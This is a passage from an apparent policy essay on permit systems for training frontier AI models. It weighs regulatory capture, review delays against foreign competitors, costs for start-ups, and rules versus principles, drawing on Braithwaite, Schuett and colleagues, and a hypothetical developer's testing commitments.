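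In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite also expects capture if only the state and the companies take part. He proposes bringing in a third party, such as a trade union or consumer group. In a permit system, a public-interest group could see the agency's file under a duty of secrecy and challenge a decision to grant a permit or drop a case. That would make it harder for the agency to favour a company in secret. But opponents of AI could use this power to delay every application, so the law would need a short deadline for challenges. Funding the agency with permit fees is also risky, because large developers could demand easier treatment in return if the law let them negotiate the fees.

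Delay is the hardest objection to answer, because a permit, unlike a notification, makes the developer wait. Smith supports licensing but accepts that excessive restrictions could damage America's position in AI. If a foreign competitor is six months behind, a 90-day review before release cuts that lead in half.

A review before training need not cause as much delay. A company that plans a run a year ahead can apply while it is still building the data centre, so a 60-day review may not delay it. Agreeing on the safety tests before training can also shorten the review before release. Security conditions in a permit may help protect a country's lead, since a competitor could catch up quickly by stealing the model.

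These replies work for a permit with a firm deadline, but they are much weaker for the open-ended pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. According to The Blaze, the sponsors would use international agreements and export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence. If those efforts failed, a country that paused alone would keep falling behind until the pause ended.

### Objections that depend on the design

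Permits could help large companies by making it harder for small ones to compete. Smith warns that complicated rules could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies". If an application cost $3 million in tests, paperwork and legal fees, it would add about 2% to the cost of the example run but 60% to the cost of a $5 million model. A high compute threshold exempts the smaller developer from applying.

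Waiting would still hurt start-ups above the threshold more than large companies. A large company can live on revenue from its existing products for six months, while a start-up with a single model may run out of money. Short deadlines and fees that rise with the size of the run would reduce this disadvantage. Legislators would also have to review the threshold regularly, because cheaper chips will bring more small companies above it.

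Detailed rules can also go out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares rules such as "follow this test protocol" with principles such as "the system should be safe and secure". It argues that rules are easier and cheaper to enforce and leave developers more certain of what to do, but that they age faster and encourage companies to tick boxes. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, supervising developers closely, urgently building up the regulator's skills and adding more rules as knowledge improves.

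Their advice rests partly on the assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules themselves. They accept that stricter rules might be better if this is wrong. A standard as broad as "safe and secure" may also be hard to enforce, because a court may hesitate to fine a developer for failing to meet it. A permit law could keep a few firm rules, such as the limit on operations and the duty to report an overrun, and leave most safety measures to a plan that the developer writes, which would become binding once the agency approved it.

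Healy and Braithwaite illustrate what such plans can achieve with American nursing homes, which had to choose a serious problem each year, design their own solution and measure the results. Many chose to reduce how often they tied residents to beds or chairs. The share of residents under physical restraint fell from 40% in 1990 to 4% in 2005. Healy and Braithwaite credit the managers' own ideas, although a national trend over 15 years cannot show how much of the change came from this requirement.

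An AI developer's plan would need commitments that are as easy to check as the number of residents a nursing home restrains. The agency would struggle to prove that Larkfield had broken a promise to test its model "regularly". If Larkfield instead promised a test after every 10^25 FLOP, its permit would require 20 tests, and an inspector could count them.
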